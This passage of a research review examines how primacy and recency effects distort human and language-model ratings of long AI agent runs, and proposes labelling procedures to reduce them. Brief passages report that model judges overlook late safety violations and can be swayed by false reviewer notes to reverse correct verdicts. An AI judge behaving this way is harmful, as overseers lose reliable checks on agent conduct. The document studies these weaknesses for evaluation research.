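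A person may leave a rating unchanged because they learned nothing, because they changed their mind too little to bother moving the slider, or because they were tired. If someone stops moving the slider after the seventh outcome, a researcher will conclude that the last three outcomes had no influence and that the person showed primacy, even if their opinion had changed.

Biswas and colleagues also found that ratings changed more often at the start of a task. About 37% changed after each of the first three outcomes, compared with 29% to 33% later. This resembles the fall in sensitivity that Hogarth and Einhorn assume for long series, but people's beliefs may also have needed less correction later. Larger surprises made a change more likely, and the assistant's failures were somewhat more likely to change a rating than its successes.

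The team then fitted 18 models to each person's ten ratings in each task. The four models below differ in whether they predict an order effect.

| Model | How the belief changes | Order effect |
|---|---|---|
| No update | It stays at the opening belief | None |
| Anchoring | It moves a fixed share of the way from the opening belief to the Bayesian answer | None |
| Discounting | It follows a Bayesian count in which each outcome loses weight with every later one | Recency |
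| Good and bad news | It moves one fixed fraction of the way to 100 after a success and another fraction of the way to 0 after a failure | Recency |

The anchoring model produces no order effect because it always anchors on the initial belief, whereas Hogarth and Einhorn's model anchors on the current one. The discounting model can produce a sizeable effect. Suppose someone starts at 50%, with a belief worth ten observations, and each new outcome reduces the weight of all earlier outcomes by 20%. After five successes and then five failures, they expect the assistant to be right 42% of the time. With the failures first, they expect 58%, while a Bayesian ends at 50% in either order.

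The good-and-bad-news model is the contrast rule with evaluation encoding, applied to successes and failures of constant strength. With both fractions at 0.1, a judge who starts at 50% and sees five successes and five failures ends at 42% if the successes come first and 58% if the failures do. These are coincidentally the same figures as in the discounting example.

The no-update model best explained 35.5% of the 656 series of ratings that the team could classify, and the good-and-bad-news model came second with 26.1%. At first sight, about a quarter of the series follow the rule that predicts recency in the belief-adjustment model.

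However, ten ratings are too few to identify a model reliably. The team generated 25 artificial series from each of several models and checked how often the fitting procedure identified the right one. It did so for 60% of the no-update series, 40% of the good-and-bad-news series, and only 4% (one of 25) of the series from the version of discounting that also lets people underweight evidence. Even if many participants had gradually discounted old outcomes, the procedure would usually have attributed their ratings to another model. The results are therefore very weak evidence about whether people discount old outcomes when they judge an AI. Comparing mirrored sequences directly would answer that question better than model fitting.

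### Preferences between two clips

Some labels are comparisons instead of scores. A person watches two clips of an agent and says which shows better behaviour. An algorithm uses many such preferences to infer a reward function, which scores situations and actions. The agent then trains to maximise that reward.

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) presents a method that keeps the reward function easy to inspect. The method divides an agent's possible situations into regions and gives each region a reward. It estimates the value of a clip by adding up the rewards over its time steps, so only the number of steps spent in each region matters. The method therefore assumes that every position in a clip has equal weight.

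A rater whose judgments depend on order would violate this assumption. Suppose two clips each spend five steps in a good region and five in a bad one, but one starts in the good region and the other ends there. The method gives both clips the same value and predicts no preference between them. A rater who counts each late step twice as much as an early one will clearly prefer the clip that ends in the good region. The algorithm must treat that preference as noise or attribute it to some other difference between the clips.

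One argument for playing two clips side by side is that it removes temporal bias, because neither clip is fresher in the rater's memory. This should reduce any bias towards the clip shown second, but late moments within each clip can still count more than early ones. For example, suppose good steps score +1, bad steps score −1 and each late step counts double. A clip with five bad steps followed by five good ones scores +5, and a clip with the same steps in the opposite order scores −5, even if the two play together. Side-by-side viewing also divides the rater's attention, which could introduce other errors.

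Bewley and Lecue's main experiments with people did not test this argument because they did not compare different layouts. The researchers collected preferences from 62 people in a survey and, in a separate experiment, from one person while the agent was training. They measured success by whether an agent trained on the learned reward performed well. In the survey experiment, the agent performed well at landing a spacecraft and balancing a pole, but not at driving a car to a goal or finding food in a maze.

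Bewley and Lecue attribute the maze failure to a related problem. Most recorded clips in which the agent reached the top third of the maze also ended at the food. The algorithm spread the credit for a good clip evenly over its steps, so it rewarded the whole top third and left the trained agent with no incentive to go on to the food. An algorithm can therefore credit the wrong moments even if the raters weighed every moment correctly.

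### Language models as raters

Developers also use language models as raters. A model may score one trajectory or choose the better of two answers. Two different biases can arise, and tests for one can miss the other.

Answer-position bias is a preference for whichever answer appears in a particular position, such as the first of two. Evidence-order bias is an effect of the order in which evidence appears within a single record, so it can occur even when a rater judges one long trajectory on its own.

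| | Answer-position bias | Evidence-order bias |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher changes | Which answer comes first | Where an item falls inside one record |
| Sign of the bias | The preferred answer changes | The score or label of the record changes |
| Effect of averaging over both answer orders | Cancels a constant bias | Leaves the bias in place |

Suppose two agents write equally good reports and each gets one date wrong, the first agent near the beginning and the second near the end. A language model with recency bias gives more weight to the later error, so it prefers the first agent's report, even after a researcher swaps the order of the two reports. It therefore passes the usual consistency test, although its preference depends entirely on where the errors are. A model that always favours whichever report it reads first fails the test, even if it weighs all parts of each report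 evenly.

The two biases can also mix when both answers are part of one long prompt. If a model gives more weight to whatever it reads last, this helps the second answer when both are good and hurts it when both are bad. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, for example, two answers scored +1 come out at 0.4 and 0.6, while two scored −1 come out at −0.4 and −0.6. A fixed preference for the second position would favour the second answer in both cases, so testing pairs of good answers and pairs of bad answers can help to separate the two explanations.

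The most direct way to test for evidence-order bias is to move one item through every position in a record and leave the rest unchanged, which gives a weight for each position. The item must mean the same thing wherever it appears, as a wrong date in a list of independent facts usually does.

Testing whether an error's position in a record affects the judgment is easier with a language model than with a person, because the model can read every version from scratch, while a person would recognize the record the second time. The researcher can also use the probability the model assigns to each label. If moving an error lowers the probability of a "pass" from 0.97 to 0.90, the model will usually give the same label, but the odds of a pass have fallen by a factor of 3.6. On a borderline record, the same change in odds could change the label.

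A researcher should first check that these probabilities vary, because they barely varied in Kang's small language model. Kang's results also changed with the answer labels, so the effect of a format change could be mistaken for an effect of order.

Tests borrowed from psychology need some adaptation. Asch's list of traits may have been discussed in a language model's training data, in which case the model could reproduce the well-known result without weighing the traits as people do. New lists would avoid this problem. Results from short lists of adjectives also might not extend to a trajectory with hundreds of steps.

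When a language model plays a role, such as a doctor who states a belief after each test result, each stated belief normally stays in the text that the model reads before its next answer. The earlier number can then act as an anchor. Unlike the judge in the belief-adjustment model, however, the language model can usually still read all the earlier evidence. A researcher can test how much the stated numbers affect the final belief by removing them from the text, or by asking for only one belief at the end, while keeping the evidence in the same order.

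## Which order effects to expect when raters watch a long agent trajectory

Predictions about how people label a long trajectory have to come from theory and from experiments on other tasks. The example in this section is a 60-step run, a typical length for a coding agent. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent eight times on each of 150 software problems. The runs had a mean length of 61.2 steps and a median of 58.

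### What the belief-adjustment model predicts

Hogarth and Einhorn count a series of 17 or more items as long, so a 60-step run is long if each step is one item. Most runs contain both progress and mistakes, so the evidence is mixed. The items are complex, since a single step can include a command and pages of output. The rater usually gives one label at the end.

Two parts of the model have opposing effects on how raters judge a long trajectory. Complex items make the rater update while watching, and the contrast rule then gives late evidence more weight. A mistake after 50 good steps lowers the rater's opinion more than a mistake after four, because the opinion is higher by then. Only the assumption that sensitivity to new evidence falls over a long series favours primacy, and the label will show primacy only if sensitivity falls fast enough to outweigh the contrast effect.

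The evidence for the assumption is poor. Pinsker's investors showed recency after 20 and 40 items of news, and so did the Dutch regulators after 18 pieces of evidence. The people who checked 40 face-detector images for Pesenti and colleagues gave almost the same final rating whether most errors came early or late.

Qiao and Lagnado discuss another possibility, Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model. It holds that people who answer only once build a coherent explanation of the events, so the order of the evidence should matter little. A trajectory already presents events in the order they happened, so its story should be easy to build. A rater might trace a failed test at step 58 back to a misread file at step 5 and blame the early mistake for most of the failure. A step's weight would then depend on what it caused rather than on its position.

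### One error at step 5 or step 55

Suppose a run has 59 good steps and one error, at either step 5 or step 55. The error is equally serious in both places and has no effect on the other steps. Two assumptions from earlier sections lead to opposite predictions about whether the error counts more early or late.

| Assumption | Error at step 5 | Error at step 55 | Counts more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new step reduces the weight of everything before it to 88% | 0.0009 | 0.53 | The late error, about 600 times |
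| Sensitivity starts at 0.3 and falls by 15% per step | 0.157 | 0.00005 | The early error, about 3,400 times |

In the first row, 55 steps follow the early error, so it keeps 0.88⁵⁵ of its weight, and five steps follow the late error, so it keeps 0.88⁵. In the second row, the error's strength is 0.3 × 0.85⁴ at step 5 and 0.3 × 0.85⁵⁴ at step 55.

The figures in the second row show how strongly the rater reacts when the error arrives. Later steps then wear some of that reaction away. Under the contrast rule with evaluation encoding, a good step of strength s raises a belief S by s(1 − S), and an equally strong bad step lowers it by sS. The two results always differ by s, whatever the belief was. Each later step shrinks the difference by a factor of 1 minus its own strength. Replacing a good step k with an error therefore lowers the final belief by:

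sₖ × (1 − sₖ₊₁) × (1 − sₖ₊₂) × … × (1 − s₆₀)

When the rater's sensitivity falls by 15% per step, the early error lowers the final belief by 0.062 and the late one lowers it by 0.00005. Starting from 0.5, this rater ends at 0.88 with the early error and 0.94 with the late one. A rater who gives every step a strength of 0.1 ends at 0.999 with the early error and 0.94 with the late one.

The formula covers both assumptions. If the strength stays at 0.12, each step leaves 88% of the earlier influence, as in the first row of the table. If it starts at 0.3 and falls, the late error lowers the rating more when the fall is 6% per step or less, and the early error lowers it more when the fall is 7% or more. The direction of the order effect therefore depends on a small difference in a rate that no one has measured for raters.

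The discount of 0.88 comes from experiments with only a few samples, and the 15% fall in sensitivity is only an illustration. Applying either figure to 60 steps implies that the rater practically ignored half the run, which is implausible. The discount gives the first 30 steps about 2% of the total weight, and the falling sensitivity leaves the last 30 with less than 1% of the total sensitivity.

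### What counts as one item

Raters may revise their opinion at the end of each phase of the work rather than after every step. For a coding agent, the phases might be searching the code, writing a fix and running the tests. If the 60 steps form six phases of ten, and raters treat each phase as one item, the early error is in the first item and the late error is in the last.

| Assumption, applied to phases | Error in phase 1 | Error in phase 6 |
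|---|---|---|
| Each new phase reduces earlier weight to 88% | 0.53 | 1 |
| Sensitivity starts at 0.3 and falls by 15% per phase | 0.30 | 0.13 |

The two assumptions still disagree about the direction, but one error now counts only about twice as much as the other.

Grouping can also reverse the belief-adjustment model's prediction. If the rater groups a 60-step run into items of five or more steps, the series has at most 12 items and counts as short. The model predicts recency for a short, mixed series of complex items with one answer. Groups of three steps make 20 items, a long series with a force toward primacy. Groups of four make 15 items, a length for which the model makes no prediction. A researcher who does not know how raters group the steps can't tell which prediction applies.

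Software for labelling agent runs faces a similar problem. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Annotrace* that text-labelling tools don't represent steps, tool calls or tasks that one agent hands to another, so the smallest unit is unclear. Their tool turns each run into a nested list of steps. On one collection of runs, it exactly reproduced the 235 units that people had marked by hand. The list determines which units a rater labels, but the rater's opinion may still change in larger or smaller units.

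Qiao and Lagnado considered whether their participants treated a block of four pieces of evidence as one item. That could have produced recency even among people who answered only after each block, but they found no recency in that group. In a second experiment, 93 people judged one side's evidence piece by piece and then the other side's as a block. The average probability of guilt was 61% when the prosecution's block came last and 55% when the defence's did. This 6-point difference was not significant, but its margin of error was about 10 points. Judging the last evidence as a block may remove recency, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it.

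### When late steps deserve more weight

The last steps of a run often show whether the task succeeded. If the rater is grading pass or fail, a reliable test result at step 59 can properly outweigh almost everything before it. Late errors may also be harder to repair because an agent limited to 60 steps has only five left after an error at step 55.

Similar reasoning applies to short clips. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares a clip of a car speeding towards a wall with one of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. If only the scrape has incurred a penalty so far, the car about to crash has the higher total reward. Most people would probably prefer the car that escaped, because it ends in a much better position.

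Knox and colleagues capture this with regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, regret is:

value of the starting state − (rewards during the clip + value of the final state)

The value of a state is the total reward an ideal agent could still collect from there. A clip therefore earns credit for improving the agent's position, and the final state matters because of the reward still available from it.

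They tested the idea on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared clips of a delivery van on a grid of streets. Among pairs with the same difference in summed rewards, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more (correlations of about 0.3). Regret also predicted the preferences better than summed rewards did. Its average error was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for guessing. A researcher who assumed that only summed rewards should matter might mistake part of this preference for recency.

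This argument does not apply when two runs start in the same state, have predictable transitions and have both finished. Knox and colleagues show that regret and summed rewards give the same preferences in that case. A finished run has no future rewards, so extra weight on its last steps is justified only if those steps earned more reward or revealed more about the result.

An early mistake can deserve little weight if the agent later repaired it. Annotators for TrajErrBench, the benchmark in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), marked the critical error in each run and were told not to choose mistakes that the agent later corrected. This makes sense when the label is meant to explain why a run failed, but a repair matters less when the label is about safe conduct. An agent that deletes a customer's records and then restores them from a backup has still taken a serious risk.

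Shen and colleagues measured how much each step in an agent's failed runs changed its chance of success. They restarted the agent many times from different points in those runs and counted how often it went on to succeed. The drop in this success rate from one step to the next is that step's contribution to the failure. Suppose an agent starts with a 60% chance of success. An error at step 5 lowers it by 35 points to 25%, a partial repair at step 30 raises it by 15 points to 40%, and an error at step 55 lowers it by 40 points to zero. The net loss equals the original 60 points, so this method divides responsibility for the whole failure among the steps. Researchers could compare a rater's position weights with these contributions instead of expecting equal weights.

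Measured recoveries were rare, with clear rises on only two curves. But Shen and colleagues built curves only for failed runs, so they would have missed most successful repairs.

They also asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each of 47 failed runs. Of the models' 162 labels, 88 fell after the steps where the chance of success dropped most, 67 before them and 7 on them. A human annotator who did not know the outcomes labelled 30 failed runs and found a mistake in 23. Of those 23 labels, 18 came after the largest drop. This suggests that people may notice a failure late, though the labels are one person's work and naming a first mistake is different from rating a whole run.

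Such lateness may not be a recency effect. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a collection of 1,140 failed runs with human labels, cautions that the root of a failure may be impossible to recognize when it occurs. A rater who updates while watching may give an early mistake little weight because it still looks harmless. To correct this, the rater would have to reinterpret the mistake once its consequences appear, which the belief-adjustment model does not allow.

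Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, show how much hindsight can change the judgment of a step. Six AI models scored actions from household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as heating a mug before putting it on a table. Each model scored the same actions twice, once seeing only the record up to that point and once seeing the whole record. All six gave higher scores with the whole record, and one model's average rose from 0.41 to 0.59. All these runs had succeeded, so some of the increase was deserved.

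### How the rating conditions change the prediction

The conditions under which people rate could change the size or direction of the order effect. These predictions are for human raters.

| Condition | If yes | If no | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater knows beforehand that they will have to judge | Updating while watching, so recency unless sensitivity falls quickly | Reliance on recall, so the last steps count most if the question comes immediately | Good that the two kinds of judgment differ, weak for direction in long runs |
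| The rater answers throughout the run | Recency | Recency if the rater thinks in a few phases, a force toward primacy if in single steps | Good for recency in short series, weak for long ones |
| The rater is tired | A shift toward primacy | Less primacy | Weak, from one study of short impressions |
| The rater can scroll back | A smaller order effect | A larger one, probably recency | Very weak, with no direct test |
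| The rater sees the outcome | More weight on the last steps, partly justified | More weight on mistakes that are visible at the time | Weak, mostly from language models |

If raters did not know they would have to judge the trajectory, a delay before they label it could reverse the predicted order effect, as it did when people rated a holiday that either improved or got worse. A delay should matter less for raters who have already formed an opinion.

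Raters who have to give a pass or fail after each phase could show primacy instead of recency. In the experiment where people chose a side halfway through, they gave more weight to the evidence before their choice. Recency is therefore a safer prediction when raters give a score after each phase than when they give a pass or fail.

In the 60-step example, tiredness would make a rater's sensitivity fall faster. If a fresh rater's sensitivity fell by 5% per step and a tired rater's by 10%, the late error would lower the fresh rater's final belief more than the early error would, and the opposite would be true for the tired rater. The study of students after an exam weakly supports such a shift.

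Raters may be able to correct for forgetting by replaying or scrolling back. Bewley and Lecue expected people who watch videos to favour later and more intense moments (the peak-end rule), so they looped their clips without a time limit to let raters review every part. They hoped this would partly reduce the bias but did not test whether it did. Rewatching a looped clip of a few seconds is also much easier than rereading 60 steps.

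Access to the record may not be enough to judge a trajectory well, even for a language model, which does not tire of rereading. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested model judges on long computer tasks and found that being able to revisit screenshots and actions did not by itself make them good judges. They also had to choose the relevant evidence and work out what it implied about the user's request. A human rater who scrolls back only to the last visible error could give late steps even more weight.

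Seeing the outcome can also blur the differences between steps. Liu and colleagues gave one model 462 complete runs and asked it two questions about each action. When they asked whether the task would succeed after the action, actions that achieved a subgoal scored 0.63 on average and actions that changed nothing scored 0.58. When they asked whether the action had helped, the averages were 0.66 and 0.30. A person who knows that a run succeeded may likewise give every step similar credit. This would hide an order effect in the step ratings, but only because they would carry little information about the steps.

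### Language models may differ from people

Language models do not simply follow the most recent evidence either. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for models that score agent runs, reports that these models often fail to penalize a safety violation at the end of a run if many harmless, successful turns came before it. The paper calls this "compliance inertia." The contrast rule predicts the opposite, a harsher penalty after a good run, so falling sensitivity would explain the pattern better. But the judges might also overlook the same violation at the beginning, so the pattern is not yet evidence of primacy.

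Model judges also do worse on long runs, especially at finding the first error. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), accuracy on individual steps was 4 to 13 percentage points lower for the longest quarter of runs, and accuracy at finding the first error was 11 to 22 points lower. A failure to weigh early steps could explain the drop in finding the first error, but so could false alarms, even in a judge with no position bias. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of good steps would reach an error at step 5 without a false alarm 81% of the time, but an error at step 55 only 6% of the time.

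### Observations that would separate the predictions

Adding routine steps to a run would distinguish a steady discount from falling sensitivity, because under a steady discount an error's effect on the rating depends on how much comes after it, while under falling sensitivity it depends mainly on how much comes before.

| Change to the 60-step run | Discount of 0.88 per step | Sensitivity that falls by 15% per step |
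|---|---|---|
| Add 20 routine steps at the end, after an error at step 5 | The error's weight falls to a thirteenth | Almost no change |
| Add 20 routine steps at the start, before an error at step 55 | No change | The error's strength falls to about a twenty-sixth |

If neither change had much effect, the rater is probably grouping steps into phases or building a story. If each phase is ten steps long, raters who update by phase should give the same weight to errors at steps 41 and 49 but a different weight to one at step 51. For raters who build a story, an early error that causes later failures should lower the rating much more than an equally visible one that causes none, and an error's position should make little difference when the consequences are equal.

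The contrast rule also predicts that the same late error at step 55 will lower the rating more after a good run than after a poor one. Compliance inertia would produce the reverse, with a good run protecting the agent from the penalty.

To tell faulty recency from sound inference, researchers could compare how heavily raters penalize early mistakes that the agent repaired and early mistakes that it didn't. Raters who have lost track of the early steps will penalize both kinds lightly, while raters who reason soundly will penalize an unrepaired mistake more if it still matters for the question they are answering.

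Another reason raters might give the last steps extra weight is that those steps show the result. If so, the extra weight should shrink when raters know the result before they start watching. If late errors that don't affect the result still lower ratings more than early ones, the result cannot explain the difference.

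## Labeling procedures that reduce or expose order effects

Developers need labels before anyone has measured how raters weigh the steps of a long run. They can still choose a procedure that reduces order effects and measure the effects that remain.

### How people label long runs now

Many recent datasets of failed runs include a label for the step that caused the failure. Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science labelled the runs in *LongRCA Bench*, which average 156 steps. They read the task, the whole run and its official result, then named the responsible agent and the step that caused the failure. A language model wrote factual summaries to help them navigate the run. Labelling a run typically took 30 to 40 minutes.

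For 294 of the runs, two or three people labeled each one independently, giving 310 pairs of labels. The two people chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%.

Low agreement of this kind is not itself an order effect, which would shift labels in one direction rather than scatter them. The scatter here seems to come largely from disagreement about who was at fault. The median gap was 0 steps for pairs of annotators who blamed the same agent and 42 for pairs who blamed different agents. When they blamed different agents, one annotator may have blamed the plan and the other the action that carried it out.

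Scatter in the labels can also do little harm. The research team rescored six automatic methods for finding the cause of a failure against 10,000 random selections from the annotators' labels, and the method that found the exact step most often ranked first every time. But this check cannot detect a bias that all the annotators share, such as giving too much weight to late steps, because they would agree closely and still be wrong.

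Three people labelled each run in TrajErrBench, the benchmark in *TRAJDEBUG*. Their agreement, measured by κ (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.91 for customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120. Length may explain the difference, but code is also harder to follow.

Other teams save time by having a model check the runs first. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three experienced data scientists checked only the steps that a model judge had flagged as errors, which took about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 for a data-science run. The annotators agreed well (0.78 on a measure similar to κ), but they never saw runs without a flag. They also saw the full record of each run, while the model judges saw only the record up to the step they were judging. The judges may therefore miss an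 error that looks harmless when it happens, in which case no annotator would check it.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that work through a command line. A model drafted the labels for each run and cited its evidence, then two people independently read the complete run and set the final labels. Their agreement (κ) ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across labels. Some of that agreement may come from the draft, since both people started from the same one.

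In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) relied less on the annotator's impression of the run. They worked with agents that operate a desktop computer, and first did each task correctly themselves, recording the right value at every step. Software then compared each failed run with this reference to find where it went wrong, and people verified the result. This method should be much less open to order effects than unaided reading, but it works only when someone can establish the right values in advance.

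### Scoring the parts instead of the whole

A rater can score each phase of a run separately, and a rule chosen beforehand can combine the scores. The rule then determines how much each phase counts. If a rater gives six phases 5, 2, 4, 4, 5 and 4 points out of 5, the average is 4 and the lowest score is 2. Both would be the same if the phase that scored 2 came last.

This differs from asking for an updated overall score after each phase, which usually produces recency in short series. A team that introduced running scores to correct primacy in its raters might replace it with recency.

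The rule also has to cover mistakes that the agent later repairs. *TRAJDEBUG* examined 50 failed runs closely and found an average of 7.6 errors per run. Of the errors other than the one critical error in each run, the agent later repaired 61.9%, 31.4% persisted to the end, and the rest remained but did no harm. A rule that takes off a point for every error would take 7.6 points off the average run, although only about three of those errors lasted and mattered.

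Scoring every step at 20 seconds each would add 52 minutes to an average run in LongRCA Bench. Scoring phases instead takes much less time, but someone has to decide where each phase begins.

Separate scores do not remove every order effect, because a rater who has just seen a serious mistake may judge the next phase more harshly. The combined score may also measure something different from an overall rating. Müller's participants may have been right to rate a flawed sequence below the average of its parts, since one missed person on a railway track matters more than nine correct images.

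### A rubric written before anyone watches

Hu and colleagues scored runs with a rubric of yes-or-no criteria with fixed weights, and counted a run as a success only if it met all of them. A criterion such as "the delivered order matches the customer's usual one" has the same answer whether the mistake came early or late. A rubric also prevents raters from choosing the standard after forming an impression.

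Someone has to write and test the criteria for each task, and raters may ignore any mistake the writer did not foresee. Criteria about results also miss risky behaviour that happened to end well. Adding a vague criterion such as "the agent worked carefully" would bring back the problem, because the rater would have to form an overall impression to apply it.

The definitions in a rubric can also shift labels towards early or late steps, even when the rater is unbiased. Two of the datasets include runs on the coding tasks in SWE-bench Pro. In LongRCA Bench, the cause of failure in these runs came on average a quarter of the way through, while critical errors in TrajErrBench often came in the middle or later. The datasets used different agents and different labeling rules. In LongRCA Bench, if an instruction was already wrong, the label goes on the instruction rather than on the later step that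 carried it out, which makes labels earlier. A researcher comparing the two datasets could mistake the effect of this rule for primacy.

Practice with the rubric may help too. The LongRCA Bench annotators first labelled 100 runs to improve how they searched and recorded evidence. In that round, pairs of annotators chose the same step 24.7% of the time, compared with 40.3% afterwards. The later runs were different, so practice may not be the only reason for the improvement.

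### Notes, a second pass and free navigation

Junior auditors who went back over the evidence showed no detectable recency effect. Raters of agent runs may need a second pass even more, because on a first reading they have usually passed a mistake by the time its effects appear. Hu and colleagues found that 78.1% of errors became visible at least three steps after the step that caused them, with a median of 17 steps.

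Notes with step numbers make it easier for raters to find a step again. But raters write down what looks wrong at the time, so their notes will tend to leave out mistakes that seemed harmless. A second pass should therefore start from the problems in the final result and trace each one backwards, instead of rereading only the noted steps. This could add half an hour to labeling a long run. Raters should also wait until after the second pass to give a score, since people tend to defend a position once they have committed to it.

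Free navigation lets raters go back without a formal second pass, and it takes little extra work if the software already displays the run. But raters then choose what to read. They may jump to the end first and read the rest knowing how the run turned out, or rely on a summary and never open the step where the error occurred. LongRCA Bench required annotators to support each label with the original record, which limits the second problem.

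If raters can open the steps of a run in any order, a log of which steps each rater opened, and when, would provide evidence about order effects. Raters who read straight through see the last steps last, so their labels alone can't separate the effect of a step's place in the run from the effect of when they saw it. When some raters read in a different order, a researcher can estimate the two effects separately. But raters choose their own reading order, so those who start at the end may differ in other ways too.

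The design of the screen could also influence order effects. In *Can Cognitive Biases during Consumer Health Information Searches Be Reduced*, Lau and Coiera (2009) had 227 undergraduates use a search engine to look up health information and answer questions, with either an ordinary interface or one of two designed to counter anchoring and order bias. The experiment's design is more useful to rating teams than its figures, because people can read search results in any order, while the steps of a run depend on one another. A rating tool could, for example, show a rater's saved steps side by side before asking for a score. A test of this would need a comparison group using the ordinary screen.

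### Showing or hiding the outcome

Knowing a run's result may make the same steps look better or worse to someone rating how carefully the agent worked. These raters don't need the result, though annotators looking for the cause of a failure do need to know that the run failed. But if the result is hidden, raters will try to infer it from the last steps and may give those steps extra weight.

One compromise is to have raters label each item before seeing the result and again afterwards. The difference shows how much hindsight changed the rating, although the first label may anchor the second. Using separate groups avoids this anchoring but needs twice as many raters.

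Zhao and colleagues separated hindsight from what was visible at the time by marking three points in each failed run. The agent had made the error that decided the outcome by step 7 in half of the runs. Runs were typically beyond recovery by about step 12, and the first visible sign of failure came at about step 16. A rater judging the agent's care could look for the deciding error, and one judging whether a supervisor should have stepped in could look for the first visible sign.

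They also had a model read only the beginning of a run, without the result, and predict whether the run was already beyond recovery. The test used 2,659 such beginnings, cut from 600 runs at different points. Human raters could do the same. If each person sees only one cut of a given run, no one's rating of an early step can depend on what came later. However, this requires a separate group of raters for every cut, and none of them can judge the run as a whole.

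Notes from earlier reviewers can have an effect similar to that of the outcome. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave model judges a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts, even though the judges could run tests and inspect files. For the two Claude models, most of these reversals came after the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion.

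In an experiment with model judges, notes that asserted an error changed the judgments far more than notes that asked the judges to check for one. Teams that use model-drafted labels could therefore try wording the draft as a question, such as "Did step 12 use the right price?" The experiment did not test people, who may respond differently.

### Raters who start at different phases

If raters start at different phases, not all of them read the run's early steps first. Suppose raters show recency, and the weights they give six phases rise steadily from 1 for the first they read to 6 for the last. If everyone reads in order, the final phase counts six times as much as the opening one. If half of the raters instead start at phase 4, continue to the end and then read phases 1 to 3, the average weights for the six phases are 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, so the largest is 1.8 times the smallest.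 If six raters each start at a different phase and wrap around in the same way, every phase has an average weight of 3.5.

Six raters at 35 minutes each would spend three and a half hours on one run. The method also balances the bias across the group but doesn't remove it from any individual label, so it is little help to a team that can assign only one rater per run.

The main distortion is missing context. A rater who starts at phase 4 may see the agent delete a file without knowing that it made a backup in phase 2. A short factual summary of the earlier phases would help, but it would also give the rater a first impression of those phases. Differences between the groups could then come from the summary or the missing context as well as from order.

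### Shorter sessions

There is some evidence that people's labeling changes as they work through a large dataset. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement fell from a κ of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two. The increase was consistent for two of the three annotators, and the researchers interpret it as a sign of labeling on autopilot.

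Longer runs can also occur by chance. In the final dataset, 15% of the tweets were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. An annotator who carefully labelled this mix in random order would produce runs averaging about 1.6 labels. With shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the average would be about 1.9. Some of the increase could therefore come from later batches containing more tweets of one kind. Comparing each annotator's runs with the length expected from their own mix of labels would be a better test.

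Timing was the clearest predictor of agreement. When all three people labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, κ was 0.98, compared with 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The gaps between labels grew in later batches, which overlapped with tests and end-of-semester work, so fatigue, outside pressure and changing standards could all have contributed to the decline in agreement. Working speed had no clear link to agreement.

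Tweets also take seconds to read, so the study cannot show whether tired raters give more weight to the first steps of a long run. Shorter sessions should reduce tiredness that builds up between runs, but at 35 minutes each, even three runs fill most of two hours. A break between runs cannot help a rater whose attention fades at step 140 of a single run. A break in the middle might help, but the rater would then have to remember the earlier steps, so the best time for it is probably after the rater has finished and scored a phase. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) also lists planned time-outs, group decisions and accountability among the general workplace remedies for bias.

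Raters may also change their standards as they see more runs. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, train agents on ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Their method allows the categories to change, so raters can make fine distinctions among poor runs early in training and group them into a single low category once better runs appear. A team that wants comparable scores needs to detect this change in standards. It can mix the same few runs into the start, middle and end of the work, though this requires extra ratings. Raters may recognize the repeated runs, so different people should see them at different times.

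### Testing with planted errors

A researcher can test for an order effect without reversing a run by placing the same error early in one version and late in another. Suppose an agent copies 60 unrelated invoices into a spreadsheet, one per step. In one version it types a wrong amount at invoice 5, and in the other it makes the same mistake at invoice 55. The final spreadsheet contains one wrong amount either way, so a rater without an order effect should give both versions the same score on average.

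The test has four parts:

1. Make an early-error version, a late-error version and a version without the error, and keep everything else the same, including the stated result.
2. Ask people who will not take part in the main test to judge the error on its own, to confirm that it seems equally serious in both places.
3. Randomly assign each rater to one version of a run, and never show the same person two versions of it.
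4. Compare the average scores. If the late-error version scores lower, the raters show recency, and if the early-error version scores lower, they show primacy.

Comparing scores with the error-free version shows whether raters noticed the mistake. If all three versions receive the same score, the test provides no evidence about order effects.

Creating the versions is harder when steps depend on one another. Hu and colleagues replayed recorded actions to restore the computer's exact state at a chosen step. Experts first corrected unrelated earlier mistakes so that only one error remained, and the team then created states from 0 to 25 steps after it. A researcher could use the same technique to continue two versions of a run, one from an early error and one from a late error, until both reach the same result.

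The error should also become visible after the same delay wherever it is planted. If the delay is 17 steps, an error planted at step 5 of a 60-step run appears at step 22, but one planted at step 55 never appears because the run ends first. Planting it at steps 10 and 40 instead would avoid this, since it would appear at steps 27 and 57.

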